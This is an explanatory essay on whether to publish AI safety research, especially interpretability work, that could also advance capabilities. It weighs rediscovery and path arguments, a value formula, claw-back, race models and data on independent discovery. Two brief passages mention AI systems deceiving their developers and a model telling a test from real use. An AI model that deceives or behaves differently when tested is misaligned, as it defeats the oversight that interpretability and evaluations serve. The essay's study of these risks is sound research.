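# Publishing safety research that could advance AI capabilities: reasoning from what others would discover anyway

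## What does the choice to publish compare?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Some of its results also help people build more powerful systems, and safety researchers disagree about whether to publish those. Publishing a result lets other safety researchers check it and build on it, but also gives it to every company trying to make AI more capable. Two arguments for publishing depend on what would happen without publication. The first is that somebody else would soon make the same discovery, and the second is that capability gained by understanding AI models is safer than capability gained by enlarging them and trying things until something works.

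Suppose a researcher discovers how a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, packs many concepts into few neurons. A neuron is one of the many numbers the model computes as it turns input text into output text. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as French text and mentions of dogs, which makes a model harder to read than if every neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traced this to superposition, in which the network represents more features (recognisable properties of its input) than it has separate numbers to store them in. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, in which two features share one number. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. If each feature is rare, the two almost never appear together,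 and a simple decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both nearly perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

The imagined discovery could help with both safety and capabilities. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could check that none of them breaks some safety rule, a hope that the AI company Conjecture described in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022). That knowledge might also show engineers how to get the same work out of a model with less computing power.

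Something close to this has happened. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, took the small model that Elhage and colleagues had built to study superposition and adjusted a training setting that controls how tightly the model packs features together. With tight packing, the model's error fell in inverse proportion to its width, almost regardless of how common the features were. Four families of openly available language models came close to the same rule (a fitted exponent of 0.91, where exact inverse proportion gives 1). Liu and colleagues then proposed that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. They based this on a toy model and curve-fitting, and did not train such a language model to demonstrate it. Their proposal would also require tighter packing, which makes neurons hard to read. So a model made smaller this way need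 not be more readable, even though the ideas for smaller models and for more readable ones come from the same theory.

### Side effects, and the future to measure them against

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model. Mechanistic interpretability, which includes the superposition work, is the branch concerned with identifying the computations the model performs. A capability advance is knowledge that lets people build AI systems that do more, or do the same with less computing power. A capability side effect is a capability advance that comes from safety research not aimed at producing it.

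The literature usually uses the term "capabilities externality", which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* by comparing models. If a model's score on a safety measure improves while its general abilities stay the same, the gain for safety is fairly clear. If its general abilities improve too, the safety score doesn't show the net effect, because a more capable model may avoid mistakes better but can also do more damage. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is plainly a capability advance, or by being more honest and better calibrated (confident only as often as it is right), which is much less of one. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities, and to improve safety relative to capabilities. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used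 the name "differential technological development" for the wider idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same standard to safety benchmarks, because a benchmark that rises with general ability lets a company present ordinary capability work as safety progress.

This kind of accounting describes only the result. The decision to publish it should be judged against the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if the researcher withheld it. Other groups would keep working, some might find the same thing, and models would keep improving by other means.

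### The debate of 2023

According to Conjecture's overview, at least five organisations were working on mechanistic interpretability by late 2022. The overview already advised researchers to be careful when discussing the theory of deep learning in public, since the answers might improve capabilities. Conjecture also published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a set of rules meant to stop research that speeds up AI capabilities from leaking. In spring 2023, Nate Soares guessed in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that the field was not yet near any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hamper its growth. But he thought a field that succeeded well enough to matter would stumble on serious capability advances before it made AI safe, and would have to go private before that point.

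On 21 April 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan posted *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which collects the considerations on both sides. Their case for publishing starts from the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Solving it probably requires many people to combine partial answers, and newcomers without connections can see only what is public. Publishing also helps researchers get jobs and gain credibility with funders, brings academics into the field, and exposes mistakes to critics who have no reason to be lenient. In 2026 Barez and colleagues made a similar case for openness, though they were concerned with attackers rather than capability advances. They argue that outside scrutiny finds failures that would otherwise stay hidden, so they see the dual use of interpretability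 as a reason to deploy it carefully rather than to restrict the research.

Hobbhahn and Chan weigh this against capability side effects, which they expect to arise in three ways. Interpretability research might directly produce a capability insight, for example if an attempt to make a network more readable also improved its performance, though they knew of no such case. It might inspire capability researchers, and they found two papers that cite work on induction heads (small mechanisms inside language models that continue a pattern) as a core motivation. It might also speed up capability work, because a developer who can look inside a model to see whether it has learned a concept can adjust the training and try again sooner.

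Hobbhahn and Chan thought the record so far was reassuring but not very informative. Most capability advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, with little help from interpretability. But they suspected that a tool's value for capabilities grows with its value for safety, so interpretability may have contributed little only because its tools were still poor. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, good or bad. For example, a breakthrough on superposition might hugely improve researchers' ability to understand language models, and might also cut the computation needed by transformers, the standard design for such models, by a factor of ten. A researcher could learn little from five harmless publications about whether to release that one, and could not take it back once it was published.

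The colleagues whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected held different views. Lucius Bushnaq thought that real progress on alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone with that understanding could probably build far better ones. Stephen Casper noted that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their tasks, which is a reason to publish those techniques. Neel Nanda cared more about which projects people chose than about publication, and warned that too much worry would paralyse the field. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general answer exists and recommended first showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group.

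Part of their post considers whether the world without publication might be worse. If deception by AI systems would ultimately cause a catastrophe, and only knowledge of their internals can expose it, then sharing interpretability research could be worth its side effects. That argument weighs the benefits of publishing against its harms, but they also compare two ways of gaining capabilities. If solving superposition made models both cheaper and more readable, a world that builds such models might be better than one that gains capabilities through scale and trial and error. 1a3orn, a commenter under Soares's post, had gone further, preferring a world in which capabilities arrive six months sooner but everyone can, and does, look inside their models.

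### The two arguments, premise by premise

The claim that others will find the result anyway has a longer history, mostly in debates about misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term counterfactual possession for the case in which a would-be attacker gets the knowledge even without publication, whether by discovering it, learning it from other attackers, or reading another group's paper. The same reasoning applies to a company building more capable AI. Bostrom stated a more general version in 2014, which the essay *Differential technological development* quotes: as long as research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom added that it still matters when they obtain it, who does so and in what circumstances. A decision about publication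 therefore needs more than the claim that others will eventually find the result. It needs a claim about the rediscovery delay, the time between when a result could be published and when others would have it anyway.

The argument from rediscovery runs as follows.

1. If the researcher withholds the result, others will find it after a short rediscovery delay.
2. They will then use it to advance capabilities about as much as they would have used the published version.
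3. So withholding prevents only the extra capability that people would have had during the delay.
4. A researcher should judge a decision to publish by the difference that this decision makes.
5. What publication adds to safety outweighs the harm of having the capability sooner by the length of the delay.
6. So the researcher should publish.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook. If a rival laboratory would publish the whole finding in three months, publishing today gives both capability and safety researchers the knowledge only three months earlier. A short delay before rediscovery therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe apply counterfactual possession to defenders. The argument favours publishing only if safety work gains more from those months than capability work does, safety researchers would be slower to get the knowledge by themselves,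 or publishing has some benefit that a rival's rediscovery would not supply.

The argument from the path contrasts two kinds of progress in AI capabilities. Understanding-driven progress comes from knowing how models work inside, while scale-driven progress comes from more computing power, more data, and trial and error, without an understanding of why a change works.

1. AI systems will reach a given level of capability whether or not the researcher publishes.
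2. At that level, systems that people built through understanding are safer than systems they built through scale and trial and error, because people can inspect and correct them.
3. Publication makes the field rely more on understanding and less on scale, so that the new capability replaces some that scale would have supplied.
4. The gain in safety outweighs any harm from reaching that level sooner.
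5. So the researcher should publish.

The argument from rediscovery and the argument from the path are independent. If three laboratories are each two months away from the result, and the models it leads to will be exactly as opaque as today's, the argument from rediscovery may still hold, but the path gives no reason to publish. If nobody else would find the result for ten years, and it leads to models whose every step an engineer can follow, the path might give a strong reason to publish even though rediscovery gives none.

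The two arguments also conflict. If others are about to find the result, the field will soon turn towards understanding without the researcher's help, and publishing can bring that turn forward by only a couple of months. The path argument is strongest for discoveries that nobody else would make soon, but withholding those would also prevent the most capabilities progress. Someone who cites both arguments at full strength for the same paper is probably assuming both that others would soon find the result and that they wouldn't.

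Several of the premises are factual claims, though the facts are hard to get. Some concern how long rediscovery takes and whether rivals would make the same use of what they found. The path argument depends on whether models built through understanding are easier to inspect and correct, and on whether a published insight displaces scaling or adds to it. Evidence from the history of science and of AI is relevant to all of these questions.

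Such evidence cannot establish that a researcher should judge the decision only by the difference it makes. That premise is ethical, and Shevlane and Dafoe reject it for cases where another group would publish the same research. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Two researchers could agree on when a rival's paper will appear and still disagree about whether that excuses publishing their own. Weighing safety against time involves both factual and ethical questions. How many months sooner publication would bring the danger, and how much risk it would remove, are factual questions. But deciding whether a lasting improvement in people's ability to inspect AI systems justifies danger arriving a month earlier also requires value judgements, including how much risk a researcher may impose on people who never agreed to it.

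## How can publishing and withholding be weighed in numbers?

A rough formula helps to show which guesses the decision to publish depends on. The one below is only an illustration and does not come from the literature:

V = B × Ds − H × (1 − c) × Dc

V is the value of publishing a result rather than withholding it. Publishing lets people use the result Ds years sooner for safety and Dc years sooner for capabilities. Each year of earlier safety use brings a benefit B, and each year of earlier capability use does harm H, in the same arbitrary unit. The claw-back, c, is the share of an acceleration now that is lost to slower progress later, because people have already used up the easy gains. It ranges from 0, where the field keeps its whole head start, to 1, where the head start is gone by the time AI becomes dangerous.

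Both delays depend on how likely other people are to find the result. Suppose that in any year, if nobody has found it yet, somebody will with the same probability r. Let D be the average delay in years, counting the year of discovery as a full year. The wait lasts at least one year, and with probability 1 − r it then starts again. So D = 1 + (1 − r) × D, which gives D = 1/r. A chance of 20 percent a year means an average delay of five years, and a chance of one in six per month means an average of six months.

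The average hides a wide spread. At 20 percent a year, somebody finds the result within three years about half the time, but a third of the time nobody has it even after five. Being unsure about r also makes the average longer than one might expect. If the yearly chance could equally well be 50 percent or 5 percent, the average delay is 11 years, halfway between 2 and 20. Averaging the two chances first would suggest only 3.6 years. So a researcher can think it quite likely that others are close behind and still face a long average delay, because the cases where nobody is close account for most of it. (If AI became dangerous by some other route in the meantime, the rest of the delay would no longer matter.)

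Researchers have measured how often scientists duplicate each other's discoveries, but a single value of r is not enough to decide whether to publish. If B = 1, H = 2 and c = 0.5, a year of earlier capability use does twice as much harm as a year of earlier safety use does good, but half of the acceleration is offset. If safety researchers would also need two years to find the result (Ds = 2), the formula becomes V = 2 − Dc. Publishing is then worthwhile if AI companies would have needed less than two years to find the capability use. If they would have needed six months, V is 1.5, and if they would have needed five years, V is −3.

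In general, V is positive when Ds/Dc is larger than H × (1 − c)/B, so the two delays affect its sign only through their ratio. If a rival would publish the whole finding, Ds and Dc are the same number D, and V = D × (B − H × (1 − c)). Changing D then changes the size of V but not its sign. With B raised to 3, V is 10 for a delay of five years and 0.2 for a delay of about five weeks. With B lowered to 0.5, V is −2.5 for the long delay and −0.05 for the short one. When rediscovery is imminent, the decision deserves less worry because little is at stake either way, but the short delay does not favour publishing.

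Likely rediscovery becomes a reason to publish when, without publication, the result would be used for capabilities sooner than for safety. The clearest case is a company that finds the result, keeps it private and can build it into its next model. Publication then gives outside safety researchers the result two years sooner, and the company only six months sooner. If the likely rediscoverer is instead a safety group that shares its work only with trusted colleagues, safety researchers would soon have the result anyway, and publication mainly helps the companies.

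### Who would have the result anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe estimate counterfactual possession for attackers and for defenders, which amounts to estimating Dc and Ds separately. They also distinguish two benefits to defenders. A paper may contain an insight that helps people build a defence, or it may only warn them of a weakness. The warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, but redundant when there is a single, obvious way to misuse the technology.

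They suspected that in AI the defenders would often be the first to rediscover a result, because large technology companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and have platforms to protect. That shortens Ds and weakens the case for publishing. Capability side effects are harder to weigh, because the large AI companies are both the most likely users of a capability advance and the employers of many safety researchers. A company that rediscovers a result can use it for both safety and capabilities, so the only remaining delay is for everybody outside the company.

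Publication makes the most difference to actors who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". More capable actors would have found the result themselves, and less capable ones can't use it. Who falls in the zone depends on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the insight, the zone includes almost every strong research group. If the release is a ready-made program for breaking into computers, it includes teenagers with no expertise. A single AI publication can contain several kinds of knowledge. The scientific idea helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, the code helps weaker groups (strong ones could rebuild it from the paper), and the finished model helps people who could not afford to train one.

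Dc is therefore an average over many users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers, whom publication affects least. In the worked example, suppose three companies would have found the capability use after six months, two years and five years. Counting only the first company gives V = 1.5. If all three would do equal harm with it, the average delay is 2.5 years and V falls to −0.5. If the first company accounts for 80 percent of the harm and the others for 10 percent each, the weighted average delay is 1.1 years and V is 0.9. So anyone arguing from rediscovery has to name who would rediscover the result and explain why most of the danger comes from them.

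Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about deliberate misuse, but they suggest the framework also works for accidents if careless users take the place of attackers. They also give reasons to expect a small B in many cases. A company can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. But nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices, which criminals exploited when they used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. If no defence exists, a long Ds has no value, because defenders could not have used the extra years. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Publishing a method for finding dangerous plans inside a model may help defenders more, since the method is itself part of the defence, but only if it works and companies use it.

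### Claw-back and overhang

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known attempt to put a number on claw-back in a 2023 discussion of language model agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in steps. Companies were spending billions on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, there would be an overhang, meaning unused potential that lets capabilities jump as soon as someone invests a little more. Christiano compared this to "dry tinder". Working on agents now would use up some of the easy improvements, leaving fewer to make when investment surged. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day.

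The claw-back can't be positive for every kind of AI progress. Speeding up every part of AI by a day brings everything forward by exactly a day, so the claw-back has to average zero. Christiano expected it to be positive where investment is low and can easily expand, and negative where investment is already high. He thought it was probably above zero for software and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. By the same reasoning, his half-day figure for agents in 2023 shouldn't be applied to work that companies now fund heavily.

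He also thought a future day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because many more people will work on the risks once AI systems become risky. They will have failures to study in the laboratory and systems much closer to the ones they worry about. Governments also respond to what AI can visibly do, so he would rather have one extra day for policy in 2023 than two a few years earlier.

Together, the two guesses imply no net loss, because the day lost now is offset by half a day gained later, when time is worth twice as much. In the formula, c becomes c times the relative worth of later time. The second term in the worked example is then zero, so V is 2 however long the companies would have needed. At the ends of Christiano's range, speeding up by a day loses a full day (claw-back 0) or brings a gain worth 0.8 of a day (claw-back 0.9). Nobody has measured claw-back for a published research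 result, and a plausible change in it can reverse the answer. Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, though he thought agents were a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. Even with his own estimates, he discouraged people from speeding them up as a safety strategy.

In recent forecasts, how much of a speed-up or delay lasts depends heavily on which part of AI development it affects. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) assessed two ways of slowing AI that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had described. The first was to delay a pretraining run, the long initial stage of training a model, by six weeks while other research continued. In the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. About 95 percent of the delay is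 therefore lost, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates what remains.

The second was a waiting period before a company may use each new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Here the delay grows instead of shrinking, although the two cases are not fully comparable because the wait applies again to every new model. Lifland similarly estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, and stressed how uncertain the numbers are.

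Both forecasts concern deliberate delays rather than published discoveries, and since they use the same model, they don't confirm each other. But they suggest asking whether a discovery only makes one training run cheaper or improves the AI systems that do AI research. In the first case, most of the head start may be gone a year later. In the second, each improved system helps to build the next, and the head start may grow. If it grows, c is negative and the harm of publishing is larger than H × Dc. Christiano had considered a similar effect, writing that when AI does much of the research, later time becomes more valuable but also harder to win back. He expected the two effects to cancel.

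### Telling people what models can do

Christiano's boldest figure was for sharing knowledge of what existing AI systems can and can't do. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harm from the resulting acceleration. The estimate covered test tasks, the results of testing particular agents, and details of an agent's design that are hard to separate from its results.

Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is harmless won't pay to protect it from theft. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

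He expected the harm from any extra investment to be partly offset. The people keenest to scale up AI were already running short of computing power and trained staff, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. They also knew the systems well from daily use, so published test results would mostly inform outsiders. Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and more efficient models, neither of which required detailed knowledge of what the models could do.

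These are sensible reasons for publishing tests, but they don't apply well to a discovery such as a more efficient way to store features in a neural network. Developers may already know how well their model writes code, but they don't know an efficiency trick that nobody has found. Publishing the trick also does little to warn governments. Christiano was not a neutral judge of the tests, since he had helped start the evaluation team whose openness he was defending. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious for all his arguments to point the same way, and replied that he had supported the team because he already believed those arguments.

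Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on an economics blog in 2026, offers a new version of the case for this kind of openness. It proposes that leading AI companies share how far they have automated their own research, so that outside experts could forecast the trend and governments could prepare for it. It presents this as a return to earlier practice, since OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020 and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Those papers contained knowledge that helps people build models as well as knowledge about what models can do, so the 5-to-10 ratio would not apply to all of their contents.

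### Work that has to happen in sequence

Soares, who had warned that successful interpretability research might become dangerous, also rejects the idea that research is good on balance whenever it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his example, making a powerful AI system safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of that work, 900 person-years can be split into five-year pieces that many people do in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join. If such a system is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is a "death sentence", even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

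The formula can't represent a threshold like this, because it uses the same H for every year of acceleration. In Soares's example, going from 30 years to 28 does no harm, while going from 26 to 24 ruins everything. Anyone who uses a constant H assumes that no such threshold is near.

His example allows for some of the lost time to be regained later. If half of a two-year acceleration were regained, the system would arrive in 25 years, just as the slow work was finished. But Christiano counts later time double because more people will be working then, and extra people can't shorten a task that takes 25 years regardless. For slow conceptual work, then, a half-day regained is worth only half a day, so an acceleration is still a net loss of time.

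The disagreement depends on what kind of work alignment still needs. Soares pointed to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where he thinks somebody had to spend years alone rethinking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields sometimes need a new generation, trained on a flawed framework, before anyone finds a better one. His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it has in wartime, and Soares himself counts studying the behaviour of existing models as work that many people can do in parallel. His objection is strongest against publishing a capability advance to enable more such studies, and weaker where the result supplies a concept that slow theoretical work needed.

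Capability research may have slow steps of its own. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that after AI systems take over research and development, limits on how much of the work can run in parallel could slow the resulting burst of progress, or prevent it if they are severe enough. A published result that saves effort on the parallel part of capability work would then hardly change when powerful AI arrives, while one that removes a slow step could bring it much closer.

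Soares also distinguished between mainstream and unusual research, which matters for choosing r. Mainstream research is fairly likely to speed up AI, but only slightly, because someone else would probably have the same idea within months or a few years. Unusual research is unlikely to speed up AI, but might do so by a lot. With invented numbers, for example, a 50 percent chance of bringing a capability forward by ten weeks and a 2 percent chance of bringing it forward by five years both average about 0.1 years. He therefore advised both kinds of researcher to be careful. The argument that others would soon make the same discovery applies only to mainstream research.

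### What nobody can take back

A researcher who withholds a result can still publish it next month, but one who has published it can't withdraw it. This makes waiting valuable when the facts are unclear. In the worked example, suppose the companies are equally likely to be six months or five years from the capability use. Publishing at once is then worth 1.5 or −3, an average of −0.75. Suppose that three months of discreet inquiries would reveal which it is. Publishing only in the favourable case is worth 1.5 half of the time, or 0.75 on average. (The wait itself costs nothing here, because three months less of safety benefit and three months less of capability harm happen to cancel.)

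Waiting can also do harm that no later decision can undo. If a company finds the result in the meantime and keeps quiet about it, safety researchers lose the head start that publication would have given them. Waiting is useful only if the researcher learns something from it. A researcher who sets the paper aside for three months and asks nobody about it will still have the same guesses.

Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to account for most of the impact. If they are right, averages are misleading too. Suppose that publishing each of nine results does good worth 1, while publishing a tenth does harm of 30. A group that publishes all ten makes the right choice nine times but ends up at −21. It could publish the nine with little thought and spend its time on the tenth. In another batch, the exception might be the result that safety research needs most.

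### When rivals can see each other

So far H has been a fixed number, but what companies learn about each other may change how carefully they behave. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled this for two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

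e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

The winner then uses the technology. With probability s this goes well, and otherwise a disaster hits both states equally. Each state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival somewhere in between. The more hostile the two states are, the lower that middle value is.

The important number is m, the decisiveness of the race. In an even race, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 52 percent if m is 1, to 65 percent if m is 6, and to 99 percent if m is 50. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting safety is hardly worth the danger.

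Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Public knowledge can reduce risk if the states turn out to be far apart, because they compete less, but it can increase risk if they turn out to be close, because they may drop almost all precautions. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with hostility at 0.9 and a capability gap of 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and so causes a disaster nine times out of ten. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a weak state can't tell that its rival is equally weak and cuts corners in case it is behind. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly become more careful if they know each other's capability, but change much less if they don't. With the settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge was more dangerous than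 secrecy only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's output of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 shows the other effect. This public demonstration by a close rival led the United States to speed up a race it had been content to run slowly. These cases show that both effects are possible, but not how large m is for AI. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

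The model supports openness about who can do what. It applies much more directly to publishing a test result, which shows rivals where they stand and gives them little else, than to publishing a technique, which also raises the capability of everyone able to use it. If the leader already had the technique, publication brings the others closer, which is the dangerous situation in a decisive race.

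*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competition between firms. In the model, when the risk of disaster is high, each firm is willing to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to quit. Openness about capabilities might help in that case by letting firms see when their rivals have stopped.

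The other is an experiment with real people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player moved 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The planned tests found no significant effect of raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent, or of a player's attitude to risk. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The effect of position was statistically fragile, and the experiment did not include a race in which players could not see each other's progress. Still, it is in some tension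 with the race model, in which a laggard that can see a wide gap becomes more careful. If companies behave more like these players, publishing proof of a large lead could make the laggards take more risks.

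## How often does someone else make the same discovery?

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton later called them "multiples", and called discoveries made by only one person or team "singletons". He thought that multiples were the normal pattern in science. If he was right, a result that one researcher withholds will rarely stay unknown for long.

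But a list of discoveries made more than once can't show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, Clancy points out that such lists don't try to cover all ideas, including the many that only one person had. The 150 cases could be a large or a tiny share of scientific discoveries.

### Scientists whose rivals published first

In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He asked whether anyone had ever "anticipated" their work, which scientists now call being scooped. 63 percent said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 16 percent said more than once. Only 1.2 percent said that somebody had already anticipated their current research. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and doubles that last figure to estimate that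 about 2.5 percent of projects are scooped.

These figures are more consistent than they seem. If the risk of being scooped is 2.5 percent per project, a scientist has a 63 percent chance of being scooped at least once in about 40 projects. So most senior scientists can remember being scooped even though the risk on any one project is small. The survey relies on scientists' own judgement of what counts as the same result, and those who had dropped a project after being scooped may not have counted it as current.

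Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used records rather than people's memories to study structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Duplicates are easy to recognise in this field because two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer. Journals require scientists to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it confidential until release, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either one's becomes public, they almost certainly found it independently.

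In 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of a protein complex on 27 March, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one on 3 April. Irvine's became public in June and Leiden's in August. If the Irvine team had kept its structure secret, a nearly identical one would still have become public about two months later.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races like this between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. Since most races have one winner and one loser, a smaller share of projects, 2.9 percent, lost a race. They also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to guess the chance of being scooped before publication. The average guess was 27 percent.

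The gap between 27 and 2.9 percent exaggerates the biologists' error, because the question described an unusually good project. Among comparable projects, where one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, the rate was 8.1 percent. The biologists' guess was still more than three times that, though Hill and Stein add that some may have been thinking of rival papers that overlap in their ideas without covering the same protein. If AI researchers resemble structural biologists, their feeling that somebody is close behind them is weak evidence that somebody is. The feeling may still affect what they do. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), scientists facing the most competition deposited their protein structures two months sooner, and did worse work, than those working on less important proteins.

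The 2.9 percent also excludes teams that were beaten before they made a deposit. Among projects with a recorded date for the main experiment, Hill and Stein counted 1,778 that a rival beat between the experiment and the deposit, and 979 beaten after the deposit, so including the earlier group would nearly triple the total. Neither number includes teams that gave up before depositing anything.

### Losing a race and never having a rival

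A researcher deciding whether to withhold a result needs to know when somebody else would eventually find it, which is a different question from whether a rival will finish first. Clancy roughly estimates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. If 2 to 3 percent is instead the risk over a two-year project, that chance rises to 74 to 82 percent. At these rates, most withheld results would stay unknown for two decades.

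The conversion depends heavily on how long a period the measured risk covers. Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent applies to the wait between deposit and release, which is much shorter than a year. If the typical wait is four months, the same risk amounts to about 8.5 percent a year. At that rate, the chance that nobody finds the result within 20 years is 17 percent, and half of all withheld results would reappear within about eight years. Depending on the period assumed, the same measurement can therefore imply that a withheld result will probably not reappear for decades or that it will probably reappear within one. Both estimates also assume a constant risk, but a team that is already at work will finish soon or not at all, and a result that nobody is pursuing today may become much easier to find as the field develops.

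Publication also prevents most later rediscoveries, because the people most able to find the result read the paper and do something else. Hill and Stein could observe part of this change. Teams that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing. They also added further structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and were more likely to use a technique that builds on an existing structure. In a list of discoveries, their papers look like follow-up work. Counts of simultaneous discoveries therefore include only rivals who finish in the short interval before the winner's paper appears. Hill and Stein's rate of 3 percent is compatible with Merton's claim that most discoveries would have had a second discoverer.

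Patents give a partial view of what happens later, since inventors don't always know what others have already patented. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, and held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares the 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 percent. That is far below the rates for scientific papers, but it includes only conflicts that the patent office noticed and took to a decision.

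Examiners also reject applications because an older patent already covers the invention. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, they cited about 14 percent as grounds for rejecting somebody's later application within ten years. After allowing for applicants who could narrow their claims and continue, Clancy estimates that at most 8 percent of patented inventions were reinvented in that time. Clancy puts little weight on this number because some applicants had probably seen the older patent and tried to work around it, while other inventors found it in a search and never applied.

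Wars come closer to showing what scientists do when they can't read each other's work. Before 1914, the titles of American papers were about as similar to the closest German titles as to the closest American ones. During the First World War the two sides largely lost contact, and their topics drifted further apart each year. In the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. These cases suggest that isolated groups often move on to different questions instead of repeating each other's discoveries. They are weaker evidence about the most important ideas. When Soviet mathematics became widely available in America, the number of papers and their citations did not change much. Clancy suggests that the best ideas may have already crossed the border, or that mathematicians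 on both sides may have found them.

### Valuable results attract rivals

Important ideas probably have more discoverers. Hill and Stein used information available before a project began to predict how many citations each protein structure would bring. More teams worked on the structures with higher predicted citation counts, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Structures that two teams found independently received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

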